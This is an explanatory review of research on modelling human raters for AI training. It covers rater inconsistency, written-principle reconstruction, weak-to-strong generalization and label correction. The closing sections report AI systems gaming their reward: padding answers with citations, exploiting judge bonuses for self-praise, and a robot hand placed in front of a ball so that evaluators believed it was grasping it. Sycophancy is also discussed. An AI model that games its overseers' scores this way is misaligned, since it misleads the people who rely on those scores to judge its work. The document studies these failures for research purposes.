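But an analysis of raters' choices can only cover features that differ between the answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair are equally cautious, the choices can't show whether raters value caution. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

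The same technique works on LLM judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. It compared five ways of extracting 32 features by counting how many passed a naming test like the one above. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between answers gave 18 features that passed, while principal component analysis gave four. Features from a network trained to predict the judges' choices predicted them much better, with an ROC-AUC of .81 to .84 instead of .61 to .66, but at most six could be named reliably. Much of what drives an LLM judge's choices may therefore be hard to put into words.

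Most differences between the LLM judges and human raters were modest. The effect of fulfilling a harmful request on an answer's win rate was about six points lower with Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people, so these judges were stricter. All three LLM judges favored concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, while people slightly preferred flexibility. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did.

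Wedgwood and colleagues report larger differences on legal questions from Reddit, where GPT-5.1 favored advice to file lawsuits or install surveillance equipment far less than Reddit users did. These results need checking because GPT-5.1 and the Reddit users agreed on only about 30% of pairs in the two Reddit collections, below the 50% expected by chance. The Reddit users also appeared to rate replies from bots highly. The Reddit users may have the opposite preferences to GPT-5.1, but reversed labels would produce the same pattern.

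### Turning choices into written principles

Anthropic's "constitutional" method trains an AI on feedback from a language model that follows written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, looking for the principles that would best reproduce a set of human choices. A language model reads each pair of answers and proposes principles that might explain the human's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle irrelevant. The final constitution contains the principles with the highest number of correct votes minus incorrect votes.

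The researchers test a constitution by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the raters' original choices the model reproduces. A model that already shares the raters' tastes would do well without any principles, so the researchers also reversed every choice in a dataset of ordinary preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from other reversed choices, so the principles must have carried information about the choices.

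When Findeis and colleagues looked for biases, the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A rule preferring numbered lists applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs, but where it applied, it predicted 73% of choices in a third dataset, AlpacaEval, and 72% in PRISM. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that raters favoured more verbose answers in all three datasets it compared. It found a clear preference for politeness in two of them, but none in Chatbot Arena.

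A written list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them, though it looks easier to understand than a set of weights. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model given a list of principles with a majority vote of the same principles, each counted equally. The two agreed on only 73% of pairs. The language model reproduced 64.5% of the human choices and the vote 60.7%, so some of the accuracy came from how the language model itself weighted considerations. After the researchers rewrote the vaguer principles, the language model reproduced 65.5% and the vote 64.6%. A more elaborate model fitted to the votes also scored 64.6%, so equal weights again did as well as fitted ones.

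Language models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. When two models both classed a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for two runs of the same model. A developer who publishes a constitution as a description of its raters should therefore say which model interpreted it.

### What pooling hides

All these findings describe an average rater, and the average depends heavily on who was rating. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters like an informal tone, the trait PRISM's annotators dislike most. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model, so opposite preferences can cancel out.

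Raters within a dataset disagree too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that on 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, a dataset with several ratings per answer, annotators chose different answers and at least one had a strong preference. A majority vote would give each of these examples a label that looks ordinary.

To find out which preferences vary most between people, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment a separate weight:

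P(first answer preferred) = σ( α + βₐz + γℓ )

Here z is the feature, ℓ is the difference in length and βₐ is annotator a's weight on the feature. In the model, these weights follow a normal distribution with an estimated mean and standard deviation, τ. Annotators differed most over the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, which had a τ of .42. The next highest τ was .22. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reproduces the dataset's instructions, which told annotators to rely only on their own opinions, so the 18% were following them as faithfully as everyone else.

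Estimating one person's weight takes many judgments, and the median annotator in Community Alignment completed only 26 conversations. Movva and colleagues therefore started from the group's weight and adjusted it as each person's choices came in. With 16 conversations per person, individual weights on this one feature improved predictions of each person's other choices by about 1%. The gain is small, but a developer can safely tailor this feature to each user, which would not be true of political views.

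*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also found that individual habits show up clearly only over many judgments. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. A classifier could tell which of the four had written a single decision and explanation 57% of the time, and this rose to 96% when it was given the average of 50. However, simple features of the explanations, such as their length, were enough to identify the annotator about half the time, so the classifier may have recognised people's writing as much as their standards.

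Differences between groups are easy to misread. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know why PRISM annotators from one region liked the model Mistral-7b more than other people did. They took 30 comparisons in which these annotators had chosen Mistral's answer, and the resulting constitutions favoured concise answers. But because Mistral won every comparison, any principle that described Mistral's style would have fitted. To show that the group values concision, the researchers would need to include comparisons that Mistral lost and check whether people from elsewhere choose differently between the same answers.

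### Five ratings that account for an overall choice

Sometimes a few named qualities account for nearly all of raters' choices. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), native Japanese speakers listened to a line of English speech and two Japanese versions of it. They chose the better version overall, then compared the two on speaker likeness, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed. Three people judged most pairs. The score for each quality is the number of votes for version A minus the number for version B, divided by the number of raters. If two raters prefer A's timing and the third calls it a tie, timing scores +.67. If one prefers A's pronunciation and two prefer B's, pronunciation scores −.33. If all the other qualities are tied, the scores add up to +.33, which predicts that A will win overall.

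This unweighted total predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A model with a separate weight for each quality predicted 92.1%. In a Spanish version of the task, where raters agreed less with one another, the total predicted 82.6% of choices.

Huo and colleagues caution that this does not show that the five qualities are exhaustive or that their sum caused the overall choice. The order of the questions is a particular concern because raters picked a winner first, and someone who liked version A for another reason may then have judged its timing and emotion more favorably. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this "halo effect" among the known weaknesses of scoring with rubrics. A stricter test would have one group choose the winners and another rate the five qualities without being asked for a winner. An even better test would change only the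 timing of a recording and check whether the overall choice changes.

### Do raters value the feature, or something that comes with it?

An unwelcome weight may mean that raters value the feature itself, or that the feature tends to accompany something else they value, as length accompanied thoroughness in the earlier example. The second explanation probably fits the −34% for sustainability in Community Alignment. About three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so annotators seem to have been marking down answers that went off topic.

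Adding a suspected correlated feature to the regression helps a little, but a regression can only adjust for features that someone has measured. *PRISM-X* (2026) estimated the effect of sycophancy on three measures of preference, with and without length in the model. Including length reduced the effect on all three measures but never removed it, so part of the apparent preference for sycophancy was a preference for longer answers, or for something that longer answers contain. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), people preferred longer answers to clinical questions, and the preferred answers tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety. The extra length evidently didn't make the answers safer, but it may have contained explanations that people wanted.

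Changing one cue at a time can separate the two readings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer to contain more of one feature, such as jargon, while keeping its length about the same. People and preference models then choose between the original and the rewrite. If people prefer the version with more jargon, they value jargon or at least respond to it. If only the preference model prefers it, the model has learned to use jargon as a stand-in for something else.

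To test whether raters reward sycophancy, a developer could keep the answer the same and vary the user's stated opinion. Suppose an answer argues that a business plan is too risky. One group of raters sees it after a message in which the user doubts the plan, another after one in which the user loves it, and a third after one with no opinion. The answer's length, tone and accuracy are the same each time, so if raters score it higher when the user already agrees with it, they are rewarding agreement. The answer cannot include phrases such as "you're right", because they would make sense in only one version.

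Raters might also choose a sycophantic answer because it has convinced them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and one that argued persuasively that the user was right. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Flattery can't easily explain their errors, because they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

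The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If raters were fooled, they need sources to check or more expertise. If they like agreement for its own sake, the developer can instruct them differently or penalize agreement in the formula. If the feature only accompanies something else, the developer needs examples in which one appears without the other, such as questions from users who want to reduce their environmental impact. If raters reward sustainable suggestions there, the −34% did not reflect a dislike of sustainability itself, and a reward model trained only on the original data would wrongly penalize those suggestions.

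## Do models of overseers judge AI output better than the overseers do?

People rate AI output inconsistently, so there is a lot of noise that a model of their judgments could remove. It is harder to show that such a model judges better than the raters, because most studies test how well it predicts their ratings without checking whether the model or the raters are right.

### How consistently people rate AI output

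In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot answers to their own real questions. The chatbot had access to stored facts about the person for only one of the answers. Ten participants repeated 75 choices three days later and picked the same answer 68% of the time. They did so more often when they had first called that answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

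Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found annotators in the PRISM data who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people score how harmful a request is. When two requests differed only in wording, a person's scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. If some wordings regularly make a request seem less harmful, a model of the raters could learn that bias.

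People judge more consistently on some other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. The raters often disagreed with one another, however. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .61 for similarity of form and .33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model of one of these raters would have little noise to remove, but averaging several raters might still help if their differences are mistakes.

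Two people choosing the better of two answers typically agree on 70% to 80% of pairs. Experts who compared long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed on 71%, and they agreed more about law than about the arts. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. In a test described in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters and raters hired from the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs. They gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so most of their disagreements were about whether either answer was better.

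Human raters sometimes agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of .97. A model of such raters would have almost no noise to remove, though the raters could still make the same mistakes.

Some published figures make agreement look better than it is. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that, on average, 63% of raters chose the majority's answer in the MultiPref dataset, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. But if four raters tossed coins, the majority's share would average 69%. MultiPref had four raters per pair and HelpSteer2 had between three and four, so the first two figures are weak evidence of real agreement.

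### How well models predict the raters

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also fitted an explicit policy to people's choices. A language model proposed features that might explain the choices, and a logistic regression weighted 12 of them. For people whose choices were not used to fit it, the formula predicted 73% of clear choices, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2 judging directly and 55% for always choosing the answer without stored facts.

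A formula fitted to data from other people predicted a person's clear choices about as well as the person's own choices three days apart predicted each other. The comparison is rough because the 74% for repeated choices comes from only 46 pairs and could easily be 13 points too high or too low. The formula's two largest weights were on headings and length, so it may reflect people's taste in formatting more than which answers served them well.

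A model can match a rater's choices more often than she matches her own. Suppose a person picks the answer she likes less on 15% of pairs, at random. If she judges the pairs twice, her choices agree when she lapses in neither round or in both, which happens .85 × .85 + .15 × .15 = 74.5% of the time. A model that always picked the answer she really prefers would match a single round 85% of the time. The limit is lower if her inconsistency comes from pairs where she has no real preference. If she chooses at random on half the pairs and always makes the same choice on the rest, her two rounds agree 75% of the time, and no model can match one round more often than that.

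A model can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the experts' 71% agreement a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. But all three experts agreed on 58% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time. The paper's own model, which reached 66%, therefore had more room to improve than the 71% suggests.

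Results also vary by subject and reward model. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. One picked the winner in 88% of mathematics pairs and 74% of coding pairs, and the other in 71% and 57%.

These figures all measure agreement with the raters' choices, so a model is marked wrong when it gets the answer right and the rater doesn't. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model's labels are better than people's. A small language model was trained on human preferences and then relabelled answer pairs, and a larger model was trained on the new labels. On HH-RLHF, the larger model scored 65.9% after training on the small model's labels and 64.4% after training on the human ones. Training on only the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about raised the score to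 67.7%. Bootstrapping predicts this pattern, but the scores came from a separate "gold" reward model, which may share the small model's biases.

### Chess players and majority votes

Machine-learning researchers have found clearer cases of a model outperforming the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to predict the next move in online chess games, without any information about which players were stronger. The games came from players rated up to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, above every player in their training data, but the third did not surpass its players.

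The gain depends on how the model chooses from its predictions. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of four blunders, each 15% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly will blunder as often as they do if it picks moves in proportion to these probabilities. But if it always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote, it plays the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, picking moves in proportion to their probabilities can never beat the best expert.

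The gain comes partly from removing noise and partly from pooling the strengths of different experts. Zhang and colleagues prove separately that a model can beat a single expert who sometimes makes random mistakes, and that it can beat several experts who are each good at different positions. The chess data combines both effects, since many players contributed games and all of them blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing, probably because those players varied less in the moves they chose. Zhang and colleagues caution that their models only removed errors and showed no new kind of reasoning.

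A reward model similarly learns to favor the answer that most overseers prefer. If 70% of overseers prefer the better of two answers, a model that always picks the more popular answer will be right every time. But if 60% of overseers prefer a false answer because it is persuasive, that model will always be wrong, even though 40% of overseers are right.

### Students that know more than their supervisors

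The chess models knew only what was in the games, but a large language model knows a great deal before any overseer rates its work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether imperfect labels could bring out such knowledge. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new questions. A much larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was

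gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. But on the task closest to modelling overseers, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Human choices were the correct answers in that task, so students that beat their supervisors had not surpassed any human.

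Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment on which errors a student removes. They took numerical features of science questions from a language model and fitted logistic regressions to them. The supervisor used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. It copied most of the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the supervisor's original labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. This last result is judgmental bootstrapping, because the student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

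The larger gains on the language tasks, where the supervisors' errors were not random, must have another explanation. An experiment with pictures suggests that it is the student's prior knowledge. An old image classifier with 57% accuracy labelled pictures for a student that had already learned to represent images without labels. The student reached 64% accuracy, and would have reached 75% with correct labels. It was only a linear classifier, much like a captured policy, but the features it weighted were far better than the supervisor's.

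A linear captured policy that uses cues such as length and number of sources has no such knowledge. It can remove random variation in an overseer's judgments and, with ratings from several overseers, pool their judgments. Having a language model code the cues can add some knowledge, because the language model may find factual errors that the overseer missed.

Theoretical work has found several ways a student can outperform its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that this is more likely if the student approximates the teacher's average prediction, which leaves out the teacher's random variation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the gain to features the student learned in earlier training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether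 the student needs any advantage at all. It studies a teacher and student that use the same kind of linear regression, with too few labels for the student to reproduce the teacher exactly.

Later tests on reward models have found modest gains. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six datasets and two model families to train student models on a weaker model's preference labels. On new pairs from the same dataset, students did better than their supervisors in 9 of 12 tests, with results ranging from 3.1 points worse to 4.9 points better. On other datasets, they did better in 22 of 24 tests, by up to 5.8 points. The title sounds more pessimistic because the paper compares students with a ceiling higher than their supervisors' performance. On other datasets, students fell an average of 6.4 points short of that ceiling, but Le and colleagues attribute only about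 1.2 points of this to the weak labels. Most of the rest came from differences between the datasets.

Le and colleagues often improved the results by keeping the student's internal representation of each answer close to what it was before training. This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from the student's prior knowledge, which training on weak labels can damage.

Biased labels can still do harm. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, training on biased labels will not converge on the right answers, no matter how much data there is. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that students can fail to beat their teachers, even with unlimited labels, if a misleading pattern appears at different rates in the teacher's and the student's training data.

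Burns and colleagues think their results may overstate how well human supervision would work. Their student models had trouble imitating a smaller model's errors, whereas future systems trained on huge amounts of human writing may predict human errors easily. To test the effect of easy imitation, they put the supervisor's opinion into each question. Students then recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

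### How much error remains when the noise is gone

An example with invented numbers shows what modelling can achieve when overseers are biased. An overseer scores answers from 0 to 100. She overrates long answers by 12 points, underrates short ones by 12, and has random lapses with a standard deviation of 9 points. Because the lapses average zero, her average squared error is

bias² + noise² = 12² + 9² = 144 + 81 = 225

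Her typical error is 15 points, the square root of 225. The table compares her with a perfect model of her judgments and with averages of nine overseers whose biases and lapses are as large as hers.

| Source of the score | Bias² | Noise² | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 144 | 81 | 225 | 15 |
| Perfect model of that overseer | 144 | 0 | 144 | 12 |
| Average of nine overseers with the same bias | 144 | 9 | 153 | 12.4 |
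| Average of nine overseers with unrelated biases | 16 | 9 | 25 | 5 |

The perfect model still has a typical error of 12 points, while averaging nine overseers' judgments reduces the error to 5 points if their biases are unrelated. Averaging also explains part of the gain in accuracy for Goldberg's averaged clinician.

When an overseer's lapses all shift her ratings in the same direction, a model trained on those ratings becomes biased. Suppose she would rate a dangerous request 80 for harm when alert, but she skims a quarter of such requests and rates them 40. A model of her will learn to rate every such request 70, her average, which is 10 points too low.

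Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators tend to give lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators scored requests about 13 points lower than the other half. Part of this gap may arise because a strict annotator who scores most requests near 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, but because nobody knows the true harmfulness of these requests, the changed verdicts may not be better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

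*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests other causes of one-sided errors, including workload, time on the task and what a rater has just been reading. Preference datasets rarely record these, so an analyst can't check for them afterwards. A developer could record them and randomise the order in which overseers see the answers, so that tired overseers don't all judge the same answers.

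### Modelling what the overseer believes

Some bias comes from a false belief about what the AI did. In a 2017 simulation, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be grasping it. Training then rewarded the AI for placing the hand in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If developers know the evaluator thought the AI had grasped the ball, they can conclude that she values grasping.

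Their model uses two weighted sums:

true value = r₁λ₁ + r₂λ₂ + ...
feedback = r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + ...

Each λ is the degree to which a feature is actually present, each ε is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is present, and each r is how much she values it. If the developer knows what she believed, he can infer the r's from the second equation and then use them with the λ's in the first.

The same idea corrects captured policies that understate a penalty because the overseer missed some errors. Suppose an overseer takes off 12 points for every factual error she notices but notices only half of them, at random. If a language model counts all the errors, regressing her scores on its counts will give each error a weight of about −6. Regressing her scores on the number of errors she noticed would give −12, and the developer could apply that weight to the full count.

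An overseer's values can remain ambiguous even when the developer knows her beliefs perfectly. Suppose she believes that any code that passes its tests also does what the user asked. She gives 10 points when she thinks both are true and 0 when she thinks neither is. The developer can infer from her ratings that the two features are worth 10 points together, but not how those points divide between them. So the developer can't predict how she would rate code that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, which is the case a developer most needs to know about. One rating of such code, made when she knew what it did, would show how the points divide. If she gave it 2 points, passing the tests is worth 2 and doing what the user asked is worth 8.

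Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity about an AI's behaviour disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed she saw. Features that always occur together cause no problem, because the developer never needs their separate values.

An evaluator's beliefs are harder to find out, because different beliefs can lead to the same approval. If she approves of the robot hand, she may think it has grasped the ball, or she may see that it hasn't and like what it is doing anyway. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need her exact list of features if they have a richer list from which a suitable linear map can derive hers. They suggest taking that list from the internal features of a large language model, but they have not tested this. A simpler start would be to have overseers record, with each rating,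 what they think the answer got right or wrong.

### Correcting labels with a few reliable ones

A small set of reliable labels can correct errors that averaging leaves in place. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that every answer has a true verdict of good (1) or bad (0), which the recorded label sometimes gets wrong. A good answer gets the label "bad" with probability μ, and a bad one gets the label "good" with probability ν. Both probabilities can differ from answer to answer. If they are known, the corrected label is

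(recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

An answer with μ = .2 and ν = .1 has a 20% chance of being recorded as 0 if it is good and a 10% chance of being recorded as 1 if it is bad. The correction changes a recorded 1 to 1.29 and a recorded 0 to −.14. The corrected label then averages about 1 if the answer is good (.8 × 1.29 − .2 × .14) and 0 if it is bad. CleanRM applies a similar correction to the loss that the reward model minimises.

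The noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate the error rates, so Pan and colleagues reserve 5% of the training data as clean labels. A second network adjusts its estimates of μ and ν until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones for similar answers. This raised R² from −.19 to .34 on HelpSteer, from .38 to .48 on UltraFeedback and from .65 to .80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest competing method reached .29, .47 and .77. Assuming one error rate for all answers gave an R² of only .10 on HelpSteer.

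The researchers created the errors by flipping labels at rates that depended on the answer, and they treated the original ratings as correct. The tests therefore show that CleanRM can correct errors of this kind, but not that it can find mistakes in the original ratings. CleanRM also handles only verdicts on single answers, not choices between two. If the experts who supply the clean labels share the overseers' bias, the corrected model will share it.

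### Measuring the gain when nobody knows the answer

When nobody can check the right answer, a developer can't observe whether a model is more accurate than the overseers. The developer can use an overseer's consistency in the lens model equation to estimate the proportional gain in accuracy, but the estimate holds only if everything in her judgments that the model doesn't capture is noise. Without the right answers, the developer can't tell whether the overseer also notices something valid that the model leaves out.

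Researchers can sometimes use later outcomes to check whether the model or the overseer judged an answer correctly, such as whether a forecast came true or whether programmers kept a code change. But people only learn the outcomes of answers they used. If an overseer blocks an answer that the model would have approved, nobody finds out which of them was right. Courts likewise can't learn whether the defendants they detain would have absconded if released. A developer could release a random sample of blocked answers, but only where mistakes would do little harm.

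For qualities such as fairness, a panel of experts can stand in for the criterion. The experts should have more time and better sources than the overseers, and the model should not have been fitted to the judgments of anyone on the panel. The test shows whether the model or the overseer comes closer to careful expert opinion, but it can't reveal a mistake that the panel shares with the overseers.

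The cleanest test uses tasks whose answers the developer knows and the overseers don't. Burns and colleagues used this design with models as supervisors, and they suggest trying it with people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. In an adult version, non-specialists could rate answers to medical questions that specialists have already settled. The developer could then fit a model to half of their ratings and compare its accuracy with theirs on the other half.

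Success on questions with known answers may not carry over to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on easy and moderately hard puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

The test also has to be large, because the expected gain is small. In the earlier example, an overseer with typical validity picked the better of two answers 63% of the time, and a model of her did so 65% of the time. If the overseer and the model disagree on a quarter of the pairs, a developer would need about 5,000 pairs whose better answer is known to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

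## What happens when an AI is optimised against a model of its overseers?

The patients in Goldberg's study had completed the MMPI before anyone fitted a formula to the clinicians' ratings, so the formula could not change their scores. By contrast, training an AI on a captured policy pushes its answers towards whatever that policy scores highly. The policy may have been accurate on the answers the overseer rated, but the AI soon writes answers unlike those. Its score can then keep rising after the quality of its answers has stopped improving or begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

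### A cheap cue comes apart from quality

In an invented example of how this happens, an overseer scores 100 answers, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. She cares only about how well the evidence supports an answer's claims, and she is perfectly consistent. An average answer has a support of 0, and each extra unit of support raises her score by 10 points.

The developer codes two cues. One is a language model's rating of the support, which contains some error and correlates .92 with the real support. The other is the number of citations, which averages 6 with a standard deviation of 3. In this sample, well-supported answers also tend to cite more, and the number of citations correlates .90 with real support. The regression gives

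J = 60 + 5 × rated support + 1.5 × (citations − 6)

The model of the overseer predicts scores that correlate .95 with her actual scores, and it would do about as well on new answers of the same kind. It gives weight to citations because they carry some information about real support that the language model's rating misses. The weights on citations and on the rating are both right for predicting her scores. But she doesn't reward citations themselves, so the model is only paramorphic, meaning that it predicts her scores without accurately describing how she reaches them.

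| Answer | Support | Citations | Formula's score | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the sample | 0 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Better researched | +1 | 9 | 69.5 | 70 |
| Padded with citations | 0 | 16 | 75 | 60 |
| Padded, with weaker evidence | −1 | 26 | 85 | 50 |

Adding a citation is much easier for the AI than finding better evidence. The formula gives it a higher score if it gives up one unit of support to make room for four more citations. Suppose that after some training, the number of citations has a standard deviation of 10 and is no longer correlated with support. The correlation between the formula's scores and the overseer's then falls from .95 to .31, even though she judges exactly as she did before.

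The developer could have avoided this particular failure, with little loss of accuracy, by dropping citations from the formula. A formula with only the rated support would have correlated .92 with her scores. The AI could still learn to exploit mistakes in the language model's ratings.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something close to this in an experiment that trained a model for legal reasoning with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. That reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

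Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested which superficial features an AI exploits first. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an LLM judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or containing particular words, and kept the judge's original score as a measure of quality. The AI learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Exploitation began after 68 to 116 steps when, early in training, the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but took 460 steps or more when the feature was clearly more common in bad answers, as self-praise was. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because ordinary training doesn't discourage a shortcut that good answers often contain. The cues that best fit an overseer's judgments may therefore be among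 the first that an AI exploits.

### How real quality rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests Gao and colleagues wanted to run, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human overseers. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

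They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed

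best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = .25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where R is 1, and returns to zero at d = 4. The peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

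Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak and made the decline after it gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model did not make overoptimisation worse, at least for the two sizes tested.

Random error in the proxy doesn't account for the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score is true quality plus independent error, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score always raises expected quality. When quality and error have equal variance, each extra point on the proxy raises expected quality by half a point. Quality falls only if the errors have a different distribution or the proxy is systematically wrong. A captured policy is best at removing noise, so its advantage over the overseer offers little protection against the fall.

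The experiment used a gold model in place of human raters, so it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Human overseers could therefore do worse than these curves suggest. However, the shape of the curves does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices.

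### Rubrics fail in the same way

Researchers have since found the same pattern with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with a cheap LLM judge deciding which criteria each answer met. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger, much more expensive one scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then slipped to about 28%, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

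The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. The answers also got noticeably worse. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

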